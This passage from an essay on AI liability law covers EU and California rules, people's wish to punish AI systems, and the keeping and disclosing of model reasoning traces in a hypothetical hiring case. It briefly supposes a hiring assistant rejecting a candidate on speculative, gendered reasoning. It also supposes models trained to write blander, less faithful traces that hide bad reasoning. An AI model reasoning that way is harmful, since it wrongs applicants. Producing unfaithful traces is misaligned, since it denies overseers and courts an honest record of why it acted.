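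Legislation is the third route by which public blame could affect liability. Lima and colleagues warned in 2022 that explanations could lead the public to blame machines and that this could influence policymakers. California's lawmakers instead prevented companies from blaming the machine. Debate in the European Parliament has also focused on companies. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

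*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have renewed calls for an AI liability law, including for harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October parliamentary debate in which Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. Both sides talked about AI as a product to regulate, and neither proposed holding the AI itself responsible.

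The public may want AI systems themselves to be punished, which these laws don't provide for. Ungless and colleagues describe experiments in which people held AI systems moderately responsible and wanted to punish them, but mostly refused to grant them the assets or independence that punishment would require. The participants also doubted that punishment would deter an AI. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims still feel wronged after a court has dealt with the developer, but stress that there is little research on what victims of AI harm want. A trace in which the assistant appears to talk itself out of calling Novak might widen that gap.

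### Keeping and disclosing traces

The strongest reason to keep traces is that they show what warnings a company had. Without them, Novak could prove that the assistant rejected her, but not that it had noted a possible innocent explanation or that the recruiter could have seen it. Investigators could also search a large collection of traces for repeated problems, such as guesses about why women leave work. California already requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and that data probably includes any traces they receive.

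One objection is that people will misread reasoning traces. A trace is written in the first person and seems to record a motive, so a judge or juror could treat it as a confession. Hindsight will also make the line about the phone interview look more important. An innocent-looking trace could also lead a regulator to drop a justified complaint.

Keeping traces also creates privacy risks. The 20 million conversations in the copyright case came from people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A trace about Novak might include speculation about health or family details she never provided, and a company that stores it for years could leak it. Developers also regard raw traces as commercially valuable, and rivals could use them to train competing models.

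Companies might respond to a disclosure rule by trying to have less to disclose. An employer could leave the trace display off, and a developer could delete traces early or train its models to write blander ones. That training could make traces less faithful, so a rule meant to reveal bad reasoning might hide it. Developers also decide what to leave out of trace summaries.

The objections are mostly reasons to control how people use traces, and don't make a good case for destroying them. Courts can restrict access to confidential material, as both the product liability directive and the ruling in C-203/22 provide. An expert can explain to a jury that the trace proves what was on the screen but may not prove why the model acted. Companies hiding traces is a harder problem, because a company that expects its traces to look bad will prefer to have none. Courts could weaken that incentive by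 drawing the same conclusion from a missing trace as Rivers drew from Air Canada's missing fare, at least when the company could easily have kept the trace.

For this to work, a company would also have to keep everything an expert needs to run the case again. The model is the hardest part to keep, because developers retire old versions, sometimes within a year or two, while the EU's product liability rules give an injured person three years to bring a claim.
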